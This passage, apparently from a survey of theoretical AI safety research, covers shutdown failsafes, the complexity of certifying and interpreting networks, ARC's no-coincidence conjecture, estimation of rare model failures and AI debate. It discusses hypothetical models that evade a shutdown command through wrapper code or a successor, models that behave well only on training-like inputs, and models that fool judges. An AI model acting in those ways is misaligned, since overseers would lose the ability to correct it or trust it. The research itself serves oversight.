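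Christ and colleagues' game also excludes both of Aaronson's counterexamples. They assume the attacker can't train a good model of their own, which rules out the successor, and they require the attacker to return weights, which rules out the wrapper. A version for shutdown commands would let the model return any system, including wrapper code or a successor. The model would win if the system ignored the command and still scored above a threshold on a chosen set of tasks. A model with enough computing power and data to train an equal successor would always win, so any proof of unremovability would have to limit those resources, and a dangerous AI might not stay within the limits. Aaronson accepts that such failsafes may be impossible for arbitrarily capable AI, and says that in that case he would love a theorem explaining why.

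## Whether a network's behaviour can be certified from its weights

A developer who has planted nothing in a model may still want proof that no input makes it do something terrible. Testing can't prove this, because there are too many possible inputs to try. But the developer also has the weights, and Aaronson suggests that theory may be most useful for analysing them. He asks what an efficient algorithm can learn from a network's weights that it couldn't learn by querying the network.

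Reading a network's weights sometimes makes its behaviour much easier to certify. If every weight leading out of one input is zero, anyone who reads the weights can see that the network ignores that input. Someone who can only query the network would have to try every possible combination of input values to be certain of this.

### The worst case

Verification researchers usually ask whether any input from an allowed set can make a given network produce an output from an unwanted set. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, proved that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, repairing an earlier proof by Katz and colleagues.

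The proof turns a 3-SAT puzzle into a network. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "$x$ or not-$y$ or $z$" can become

$$1-\max(0,\;y-x-z),$$

which is 0 if $y=1$ and $x=z=0$, the one combination that breaks the clause, and 1 otherwise. The network adds up these values, and the total equals the number of clauses only if every clause holds.

A network also accepts fractions, and if every variable is 0.5, each clause scores 1 even when the puzzle has no solution. To rule fractions out, the network also computes $|x-\frac12|-\frac12$ for each variable, which takes two ReLU units and equals zero only when $x$ is 0 or 1. (The units that Katz and colleagues had used for this purpose let every value between 0 and 1 through.) The "unwanted" outputs are those where all these checks are zero and the total equals the number of clauses. An efficient algorithm that tells whether any input produces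 them would solve 3-SAT.

A certificate for a "yes" answer is a list of which ReLU units are active. Once the list is fixed, the network is linear, and a computer can find a suitable input, if there is one, in polynomial time. An auditor could go through all of the roughly one million lists for 20 ReLU units, but a thousand units have $2^{1000}$ lists, which is too many to check.

A network is safe when the answer to this question is "no", so certifying safety is coNP-complete. Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem stays hard even for networks with just one layer and one output. October's faster algorithm for 3-SAT still takes more than polynomial time, so it doesn't change this.

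Certification is harder for transformers. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies a similar question for transformer encoders, which read text but don't generate it. For the idealised encoders that theorists usually analyse, no algorithm can always answer the question. For encoders that store numbers with a fixed number of digits, an algorithm exists, but some versions of the problem are NEXPTIME-hard, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for those versions without relying on any unproved assumption.

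### Finding the part that matters

Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, meaning a subset of the network's neurons that reproduces some behaviour when everything else is removed. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed many versions of this task for plain layered networks. Deciding whether a circuit of at most $u$ neurons gives the network's answer on a particular input is NP-complete. If the circuit must match the network on every input, the problem moves up to $\Sigma_2^p$, a class theorists believe is larger than NP. Even checking a proposed circuit is then hard, because it means ruling out disagreement on every input. Allowing a circuit slightly larger than the smallest doesn't make either version easy.

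Adolfi and colleagues found an easier target, the quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the network's answer on one input and contains at least one known neuron whose removal changes that answer. If you remove neurons one at a time in a fixed order, some single removal must change the answer, because the full network gives it and the empty one doesn't. A binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons.

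A toy example in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows that a quasi-minimal circuit can contain many unnecessary units. A network takes two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and adds the outputs of six units modulo 2. The units compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1+x_2$, $x_1+x_2$ and 0, so everything cancels except the first. The first five units form a quasi-minimal circuit because removing the first one breaks it. In the circuit made of the first three, every unit seems essential because removing any one of them changes the answer, but removing the second and third together leaves the answer unchanged.

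A popular automated method for finding circuits tests a network's components one at a time and deletes each one whose removal has little effect on behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the method gets interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would also explain why the circuits it finds often contain superfluous parts and stop matching the network on new inputs.

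Hadad and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee. They put a copy of the circuit next to the full network, feed both the same image, and use a verification program to prove that their outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other for every image in a small region around each chosen image. Their circuits passed on standard vision models, while even tiny changes to the image broke circuits found by sampling. The guarantee covers only those regions, and it shows that the circuit agrees with the network, not that the network is safe.

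### A conjecture about coincidences

The hardness proofs use networks constructed from logic puzzles. Trained networks are not constructed this way, and their behaviour may have reasons that a short proof could state. The Alignment Research Center's main theoretical bet is that such reasons exist.

The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, whose "no-coincidence principle" is that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of $\pi$, but mathematicians believe it because they see no reason for any digit to appear more often than the others. If the digit 3 made up 11%, they would expect to find an explanation.

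Eric Neyman gives a formal version in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits, which consist of logic gates that can each be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. For a reversible circuit $C$ that turns $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits, let $P(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm $V$, which reads $C$ and an advice string $\pi$ (no longer the number), such that:

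- for every $C$ with property $P$, some $\pi$ of polynomial length makes $V$ accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such $\pi$ exists.

With $n=10$, the circuit works on 30 bits. About a million inputs ($2^{20}$) end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a hit, meaning an output that also ends in ten zeros. You would expect about 1,024 hits, and the chance of none at all is

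$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1024}\right)^{2^{20}}\approx e^{-1024},$$

or about 1 in $10^{445}$.

For general $n$, a random circuit has the property with probability about $e^{-2^n}$, which shrinks faster than the number of circuits grows. In Neyman's construction, a random circuit has $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates, and each gate is one of 40,320 kinds. At $n=10$ there are more than $10^{4600}$ circuits, so many could have the property by chance. At $n=20$ there are fewer than $2^{250{,}000}$ circuits, but each has the property with probability only about $2^{-1{,}500{,}000}$, so you wouldn't expect any to have it by chance.

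Some circuits do have the property. One flips every bit, so an input ending in zeros always gives an output ending in ones. The Center believes that every circuit with the property has some structure responsible for it, and that a short string can identify this structure.

### Why the circuits are reversible

Reversible circuits may seem an odd choice. The Center arrived at them after two simpler formulations failed.

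The first formulation used circuits with one output bit, and the coincidence was that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. But $V$ could meet the requirements without any advice by running the circuit on seven inputs and accepting if every output was 1. It would accept every circuit with the property, and would accept a circuit that behaved randomly less than 1% of the time. Also, in some of the most natural ways of generating random circuits with one output bit, most circuits give the same output on every input, so always outputting 1 is not a coincidence.

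In the second formulation, the circuit had $2n$ input bits and $n$ output bits, and the coincidence was that it never output all zeros. Sampling no longer works, because a random function outputs all zeros only about once in $2^n$ tries. But many random circuits would still be constant. A reversible circuit can't be constant, and theorists conjecture that sufficiently deep random reversible circuits are indistinguishable from random permutations.

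### Why 99% and not 100%

If the second condition covered every circuit that lacks the property, instead of 99% of random circuits, there would be advice that makes $V$ accept if and only if $P(C)$ is true. That advice would be a certificate for $P$.

It would also give certificates for logical formulas that are impossible to satisfy. Take a formula $F$ on $n$ variables, and build a circuit on three blocks of $n$ bits, $x$, $y$ and $z$. If $x$ satisfies $F$, the circuit changes nothing. If not, it flips every bit of $z$. Running the circuit twice restores the input, so it is reversible. Now feed in an input that ends in $n$ zeros, which means that $z$ is all zeros. The output ends in $n$ zeros exactly when $x$ satisfies $F$, so the circuit has property $P$ exactly when $F$ is unsatisfiable. (Neyman's footnote has "satisfiable" here, which is a slip.)

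The 100% version is equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists think is false. Unsatisfiability is coNP-complete, so short certificates for it would make NP equal to coNP. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, a $V$ that makes no mistakes exists.

Allowing a 1% error rate makes the task much easier, because $V$ may accept circuits that lack the property as long as they are rare. Suppose a circuit leaves the first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the other $2n$. Only $2^n$ patterns of those $2n$ bits end in $n$ zeros, and each has a $2^{-n}$ chance of a hit. The expected number of hits is therefore one, and the circuit has the property with probability about $1/e$, or 37%. The advice only needs to specify that the first $n$ bits stay the same, and $V$ can accept all such circuits. It will wrongly accept about 63% of them, but very few random circuits have this structure.

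$V$ therefore checks something more like a plausibility argument than a proof. The Center thinks that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics probably can't prove it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. The Center still thinks it is realistic to find a particular $V$ that very likely works.

### The same question for neural networks

Aaronson would rather ask the question about neural networks, since reversible circuits may differ from them in ways that matter. In his version, a network takes $2n$ bits and outputs $n$ numbers, and the bad outcome is that all $n$ numbers are negative. A random network should produce this outcome on about one input in $2^n$, so the arithmetic is the same as before.

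The question only makes sense if random networks behave like random functions, and many don't. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out which ones do. They followed two inputs through a wide network with normally distributed random weights, scaled so that signals neither grow nor fade. If the two signals have correlation $k$ at one layer, their correlation at the next is

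$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z_1)\,\sigma(z_2)]}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the activation function, which each unit applies to its incoming sum, and $z$, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are standard normal variables, with correlation $k$ between $z_1$ and $z_2$. If $k=0$, the numerator is $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]^2$, so uncorrelated signals stay uncorrelated only if $\sigma$ has mean zero under the standard normal distribution.

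Applying ReLU to a standard Gaussian input gives a positive mean of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4, so signals that start out uncorrelated become correlated. Their correlation is 0.32 after one ReLU layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it approaches 1 as depth increases. A deep random ReLU network therefore gives nearly the same output for every input. That output is rarely all negative, so in almost every such network no input produces an all-negative output, even though this was supposed to be an outrageous coincidence.

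Subtracting $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ from ReLU solves the problem. A correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.43 and 0.36 over the next two layers, and continues towards zero. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve centred on zero, also works. The logistic function, another S-shaped curve, doesn't, because its values lie between 0 and 1 and average one half. (The text of Aaronson's talk wrongly lists "the usual sigmoid" as an example and misprints the shift for ReLU.)

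Dunbar and Aaronson proved that correlations between inputs shrink exponentially with depth if and only if the activation function is nonlinear and has mean zero. The theorem excludes inputs that are multiples of each other. For example, a tanh network without bias terms always gives opposite outputs for $x$ and $-x$.

The theorem requires very wide networks, and for most activation functions the width must grow exponentially with depth. If the width had to be $e^\ell$ for $\ell$ layers, a 10-layer network would need about 22,000 units per layer, and a 50-layer network about $5\times10^{21}$. The proof also uses an approximation from physics-style calculations, which assumes that certain small terms stay small.

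The theorem also establishes only a weak form of independence. Other researchers have proved that the outputs of random reversible circuits are independent up to an exponentially small error, but for networks the error shrinks only polynomially with the width. Two given inputs should both produce all-negative outputs with probability $4^{-n}$, which is about one in a trillion for $n=20$. An error of order $1/n$ is much larger than that, so the theorem doesn't yet show that the coincidence is rare.

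Dunbar and Aaronson end with a conjecture for tanh networks and take no position on whether it is true. As printed, it seems to fail for an unintended reason. The inputs are all $2^n$ lists of $n$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$, and each input has a $2^{-n}$ chance of producing an all-negative output. A random network therefore has one such input on average, so if the networks behave as intended, about 37% of them have none and satisfy the property by chance. $V$ has to accept all of those, so it can't also reject 99% of random networks. With $2n$-bit inputs, as in Aaronson's talk, it is again rare for a random network to have the property by chance.

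### Structure or accident

The Alignment Research Center has no proof that surprising behaviour always has an explanation. It relies on Gowers's intuition that anything too unlikely to happen by chance must have a cause. A trained network is surprising in this sense because it predicts its training data far better than a random network would. The Center's *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use it. Neyman writes that if the conjecture turned out to be false, the Center might lose faith that networks are explainable and change direction.

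Aaronson is sceptical. He suspects that a network with the rare property would by default have it for "some totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason".

Deliberate obfuscation would not be enough to refute the conjecture. If someone scrambles the circuit that flips every bit until nobody can recognise it, the advice can consist of the original circuit, the random choices made during the scrambling, and a proof that the scrambling preserves behaviour. $V$ repeats the scrambling and checks that the result matches the circuit it was given. A counterexample would need circuits that have the property without any short explanation of how they came to have it.

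The same example shows why a proof of the conjecture would be of limited use to a developer. The proof would establish that the advice exists, but finding it may take astronomical time, and an audit needs a certificate that someone can find. Aaronson mentions a stronger possibility, that an efficient algorithm could tell the two cases apart without advice. The Center instead hopes to build its explanations while the network is training.

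A former researcher at the Center also has doubts, and in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* he calls the principle the agenda's cornerstone but dubious, though at least somewhat plausible. He also objects that some behaviour has no explanation inside the network. For example, GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and the network has merely recorded the pattern. In a 2026 reply, someone who had returned to the Center accepts this for patterns in outside data, but now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system. That makes the belief easier to test, since the Center could no longer excuse a failure to explain such a system by calling its behaviour a brute fact.

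Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture as of December 2026. The main partial result is *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a March 2025 post about raising the 99% rejection rate among circuits that lack the property. Its method translates each circuit that $V$ wrongly accepts into another circuit without the property, so that $V$ can reject it on a second check. Repeating this brings the rate as close to 100% as desired, though the running time may grow exponentially as the permitted share of errors shrinks. The argument assumes that $V$ rejects at least some of the translated circuits, which nobody has proved.

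The post's author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false, but points out that refuting it would prove NP ≠ coNP, and therefore P ≠ NP. By early 2025 the Center had stopped working on the conjecture directly and was trying to explain particular networks instead.

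## Explaining a network well enough to predict it without running it

The Alignment Research Center now judges an explanation by the predictions it makes possible. An algorithm should be able to use a network's weights, an explanation of them and a description of the inputs to estimate how often the network fails, without running it on examples. This standard is easier to test than the no-coincidence conjecture, because researchers can compare the estimates with the network's actual failure rate.

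### Independent until shown otherwise

The Center's methods grew out of what it calls heuristic estimators, which are algorithms that take a description of a computation and return a best guess at some quantity, such as how often the output is 1. A heuristic estimator treats quantities as independent until someone points out a correlation, and then revises its guess. Unlike a proof, which stays valid whatever anyone learns later, the estimate can move up or down with each new argument.

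For example, a circuit might have two random input bits, $x$ and $y$, and two gates. The first gate computes "$x$ and $y$", which is 1 a quarter of the time. The second gate outputs 1 if both that result and $x$ are 1. If the estimator treats the second gate's inputs as independent, it multiplies their probabilities and gets $\frac14\cdot\frac12=\frac18$.

Now someone points out that both inputs depend on $x$. For any two events,

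$$\Pr[A \text{ and } B]=\Pr[A]\Pr[B]+\text{Cov}(A,B),$$

and here the covariance is the mean of $y$ times the variance of $x$, or $\frac12\cdot\frac14=\frac18$. The revised estimate is $\frac18+\frac18=\frac14$. This is exactly right, since the circuit outputs 1 only when both bits are 1, and nobody had to run it. A large circuit has far too many correlations to track, so a useful explanation would single out the ones that matter.

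The Center calls an estimate mechanistic if it is derived from the structure of the computation, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. The Center has no formal definition of the term, but *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose the initial estimate of the average output of a network with $n$-bit inputs is 0, and the network is then run on a hundred inputs and outputs 1 every time. Sampling would give a new estimate of about 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be $100/2^n$, because nothing found so far explains why the other inputs would also give 1.

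One reason to predict a network without running it is that good behaviour on the inputs people have tried is weak evidence about its behaviour on others. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out that training has heavily optimised a model's weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them.

### Matching random sampling

In 2025 the Center adopted random sampling as its first benchmark for deciding whether its estimates were good enough. If you run a network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs and average the outputs, the expected squared error is $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. The Center's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that, given a suitable explanation, a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well with the same amount of computation, up to a constant factor.

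More precisely, let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where the input consists of a context $c$ and a remainder $x$. For every architecture there should be an estimator $G$, and for every $\theta$ an explanation $\pi$ at most a constant factor longer than $\theta$, such that

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

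The context prevents the explanation from simply containing the answer. Because of the context, the estimator has to answer a randomly chosen question, and the explanation is too short to list the answers to all the possible questions.

The Alignment Research Center defends the principle with the example of a circuit that has 100 input bits. A simple argument suggests that the circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%, and sampling would reveal this after about 10,000 runs. If the difference arises because some gates share inputs, the explanation can include that fact. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and the circuit outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 settings by chance. An explanation can't account for that chance, but it can specify which ten bits matter, and the estimator can then check all 1,024 settings.

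Sampling is least accurate for rare failures. For an event with small probability $p$, the typical relative error after $N$ samples is about $1/\sqrt{Np}$. Estimating a probability of one half to within 1% takes 10,000 samples, but estimating a probability of $10^{-9}$ equally well takes $10^{13}$. A million samples would probably contain no failures whether the true probability were $10^{-9}$ or $10^{-20}$.

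Understanding a network's structure can make the probability of a rare catastrophe much easier to estimate. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million, its probability is $10^{-18}$. Observing it once by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take roughly three million in total.

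### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python tokens or Spanish words, and asked how often the model's top choice for the next token would be a particular target. The targets had probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, while Wu and Hilton ran it 4.3 billion times to estimate the true probabilities. These estimates are rough for the rarest targets, which appeared only about four times.

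Two of their methods use importance sampling. They search for inputs that produce the target, sample those inputs more often, and correct for the oversampling. If an input is sampled a thousand times as often, each sample of it counts a thousandth as much. One method changes the probability of each token separately, and the other takes a random walk through whole inputs.

Another method records the network's internal activity just before the last layer on 65,536 inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It presumes that the parts are independent and pairs every first part with every second part, which gives 4.3 billion synthetic records. Sorting lets the method count how many of these would produce the target without checking each one.

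The table shows the average loss for each method, where lower is better. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$, the loss is $p/q-\ln(p/q)-1$. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to an estimate about four times too low or eleven times too high.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Recombining activity | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Changing tokens separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
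| Random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Searching for examples worked best. Recombination improved with many more samples but levelled off at a worse score than the search methods, so its independence assumption caused the shortfall.

Wu and Hilton still think methods like recombination are worth pursuing, because searching for inputs that produce a particular output can fail completely. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a standard function that scrambles any text into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the hash as random gives an estimate of $2^{-256}$ for that output's probability. Search methods also add little to training, since using them to make failures rarer means training on the failures they find, which developers already do.

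Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, pointed out that Wu and Hilton's scoring first fits a curve to each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Wu and Hilton did this because their loss is infinite when a method returns zero. Parulekar and Liu replaced that loss with one that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. They also found that recombination mostly errs by overestimating rare events, since removing correlations doesn't make the two parts independent.

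Their own method reaches a rare event through a chain of more common ones. For example, nine steps with probability one tenth each would reach an event with probability $10^{-9}$. When over- and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that an auditor worried about catastrophes might prefer. Neither method is mechanistic in the Center's strict sense, since both rely on activity recorded from sample runs.

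### Networks with random weights

According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, the team then moved to theory on simpler networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) presents the main result, an algorithm that estimates the average output of a fully connected network over normally distributed inputs. The algorithm reads the weights of one particular network and never runs it.

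A unit's average output is easy to compute in the first layer. If a ReLU unit has two inputs with weights 3 and 4, its incoming sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, and its average output is $5/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx1.99$. Later layers are harder because their units share inputs, like the second gate in the circuit, and their incoming sums aren't exactly normal. The algorithm therefore carries a summary of the distribution from layer to layer, made up of the cumulants up to some order $K$. Cumulants are the means, the covariances of pairs, and corresponding measures for larger groups that would all be zero if the distribution were normal.

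For a network of width $n$, the mean squared error shrinks like $1/n^K$, but a larger $K$ takes more computation. The best version achieves a squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. The theorem applies to networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, and only when the required squared error $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/n^2$.

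In experiments on ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. The theory predicts that they would outperform sampling again at greater widths.

The advantage was greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last hidden layer so that each unit output 1 if its incoming signal exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, and tested 205 random networks. With about as much arithmetic as 5,695 sample runs, the algorithm had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of around two in a million. Sampling with that much arithmetic is worse than always guessing zero. The algorithm beat every other method they tried for probabilities down to almost 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,695.

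These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the algorithm often has a longer running time than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised the code. The Center has since developed methods for other random problems and launched a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve the algorithms.

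The larger gap is between random networks and trained ones. The Alignment Research Center compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, with each training step as the inductive step, and expects that step to be much harder. Training can make particular high-order correlations important, and the algorithm ignores these. The Center's *AlgZoo* provides trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters as challenging test cases for explaining a network fully. In its 2026 overview, the Center says that it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it in an estimator, and that continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

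### Why not prove it?

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wanted to guarantee a model's accuracy instead of estimating it. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. Proving a model's accuracy by running it on all 16.8 million inputs takes about $2^{47}$ operations.

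They then found that the models do this by paying much more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. A proof that uses part of this explanation and takes about $2^{25}$ operations guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. A shorter proof, with about $2^{21}$ operations, guarantees only 70.2%, or 34.9% without one refinement. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees.

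The guarantees weaken because a proof has to cover the worst case for everything it leaves unexplained. In the two-gate circuit, suppose you know that the second gate's inputs are 1 with probabilities $\frac14$ and $\frac12$, but not how the inputs are related. You can then prove only that the probability of outputting 1 lies between 0 and $\frac14$, while a heuristic estimator would return $\frac18$. The gap grows as unexplained errors accumulate. A hundred errors of size 1 could add up to 100, but if their signs are random, the total is typically about 10. Gross and colleagues found that small errors without apparent structure can compound through a network until the guarantee is worthless.

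A heuristic estimator avoids this by presuming that the errors are unrelated. Its estimates therefore come with no guarantee, and the parts of a deceptive model might work together in a way the estimator has not accounted for.

### From explanations to safer training

Christiano returned to lead the Center in 2026 and described its plan in *Returning to ARC*. Researchers would explain why a model does well in training, use the explanation to predict its behaviour on new inputs, and use those predictions to define a better loss function, the score that training is designed to lower.

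Suppose a model answers truthfully only when its input looks like training data. Tests on training inputs would not expose this, because the model would answer them all truthfully. But a full explanation of its accuracy would have to include the step that identifies training inputs. If researchers gave the estimator a description of inputs that lack the cues this step relies on, the estimated accuracy would fall.

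The same estimates could change what the model learns. An event with probability $10^{-9}$ and a loss of a billion adds 1 to the expected loss, but a training run with a million samples would miss it 99.9% of the time, in which case the model would learn nothing about it. A good estimator would account for the event, and ordinary gradient descent could then adjust the weights to lower the estimated loss. Wu and colleagues tried a simple version in which a small network learned to imitate a random one. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than normal training.

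Two practical problems remain. A judge has to decide which outputs count as catastrophic, and a cleverer model might fool it. Also, no formula describes the distribution of questions people will ask a chatbot. The Center would learn this distribution from samples, since nobody has optimised it to deceive us, and use mechanistic analysis only for the model. It has done little concrete work on this.

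Christiano says the plan depends mainly on two bets. The first is a broad form of Gowers's no-coincidence principle, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because people have eventually explained essentially every surprising result from a simulation or an algorithm. Machine learning is the obvious exception. Nobody can predict how often a current language model will solve random maths problems except by running it. He thinks such models are more complex than other computations but not different in kind.

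The other bet is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He rates this "less than 50-50". Mathematicians have reliably explained by hand the thousands of phenomena they discovered by hand, so he hopes gradient descent can also explain what gradient descent finds. The analogy is loose, because mathematicians can choose problems they might understand, while training rewards whatever works. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

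### Does a summary of training suffice?

Obfuscated weights could make even a simple explanation hard to find, so the Center wants to build its explanations while the network trains. It conjectures that for every training algorithm there is an explaining algorithm that takes about as long, so training and explaining a network would take roughly twice as much computation as training alone.

The full record of a training run includes all the data and every random choice, and is usually far larger than the model. Eric Neyman at the Center asks whether a short digest could replace the record for computing properties of the model. In Aaronson's formulation, an efficiently computable function $f$ turns a training record $x$ of $n^2$ bits into a model $f(x)$ of $n$ bits. Some properties depend only on $f(x)$ but may be efficient to compute only when $x$ is also given. The question is whether $x$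 always has an efficiently computable digest of $O(n)$ bits from which the same properties can also be computed efficiently.

Aaronson has a possible counterexample based on RSA encryption. Let $N$ be the product of two large odd primes, $p$ and $q$, and let the "model" be

$$f(x)=b^x \bmod N.$$

The properties are the values of $c^x \bmod N$ for other numbers $c$ that share no factor with $N$. Anyone with the record $x$ can compute these quickly by repeated squaring. No single number generates the whole multiplicative group modulo a product of two odd primes, so $b$ cannot be a generator, as Aaronson calls it. It is enough for $b$ to have maximal order, where the order of a number is how many steps its powers take to return to 1. The maximal order is the least common multiple of $p-1$ and $q-1$, and the order of every other $c$ divides it. The model $b^x$ therefore determines $c^x$, though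 computing $c^x$ from $b^x$ seems to be hard.

The remainder when $x$ is divided by the maximal order is a short digest. For example, let $N=15$ and $b=2$. The powers of 2 modulo 15 are 2, 4, 8 and 1, so 2 has order 4, which is the maximum. If the record is $x=11$, the model is $2^{11} \bmod 15=8$ and the digest is $11 \bmod 4=3$. To find $7^{11} \bmod 15$, you can compute $7^3=343$ instead, and both powers leave a remainder of 13 when divided by 15.

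With large primes, computing this digest requires knowing the maximal order, which would let you factor $N$. Aaronson sees no way to compute any other short digest that works for every $c$ without factoring $N$. A quantum computer could factor $N$, so he would like an example based on a different assumption. The cryptographer Geoffroy Couteau suggested one that uses encryption that allows computation on encrypted data. Aaronson worried that whoever set it up would have to know a secret key and withhold it, and he saw no reason why someone watching a training run shouldn't see that key too.

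Neither example directly refutes the Center's conjecture, which only concerns averages that sampling could estimate. You can't, for example, estimate $7^{11} \bmod 15$ by running the "model" 8 on random inputs. But if the RSA example is correct, no general method can compress a training record without losing some of what the record makes easy to compute, and the Center would have to show that compression preserves the properties relevant to safety.

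## Debate between two AIs as a way for a weak judge to check strong ones

A developer who can't certify a model from its weights can still question it. When OpenAI recruited Aaronson in 2022, its alignment team was most excited about using theory for this purpose. The team asked him whether results such as IP = PSPACE could show how a weak but trusted judge might force a powerful AI to tell the truth. Aaronson wrote in a post that year that AI safety experts were more enthusiastic about complexity theory than he was.

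A simple case shows why IP = PSPACE is appealing. Suppose a prover claims that exactly $K$ of the $2^{100}$ settings of 100 switches satisfy some logical formula. The verifier can't count them, but can rewrite the formula as a polynomial $g$ that equals 1 on the satisfying settings and 0 on the others, with all arithmetic modulo a large prime. The prover sends a one-variable polynomial $s$, which should give the total of $g$ over all settings of the other 99 switches for any value of the first. The verifier checks that $s(0)+s(1)=K$, picks a random number $r$, and asks the prover to justify $s(r)$ in the same way, using the next switch. If $K$ is wrong, any $s$ that passes this check must be wrong too. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so $s(r)$ is almost certainly wrong as well. After 100 rounds no switches are left, and the verifier can catch the false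 claim by computing $g$ once. The full theorem extends this idea to all of PSPACE.

This algebra doesn't work on human judgment, because nobody can write human judgment out as a formula. Aaronson raises a more basic difficulty. These theorems apply only to mathematical statements, and turning "this AI will be nice" into one might be 90% of the problem.

### The rules of the game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) replaced the algebra with a second AI. Two AIs see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. In a zero-sum game, they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. Developers would train a model by having it play against a copy of itself many times, after which it could answer questions without a debate.

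In one example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the fast service takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to settle one small point about passports instead of comparing every possible destination. Debate works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they call their central claim.

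For the theory, they replace the human with a polynomial-time algorithm $H$. If $H$ answers questions alone, it can handle the problems in P. If one AI supplies a statement for $H$ to check, the problems in NP come within reach. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question $q$, Alice wins with perfect play exactly when

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)=1.$$

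In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a next statement, and so on until $H$ decides in her favor. Every problem in PSPACE has this form, so perfect debaters can settle any of them in front of a polynomial-time judge. In the earlier board game example, two perfect players can show who wins by playing the game, and the judge only needs to know the rules.

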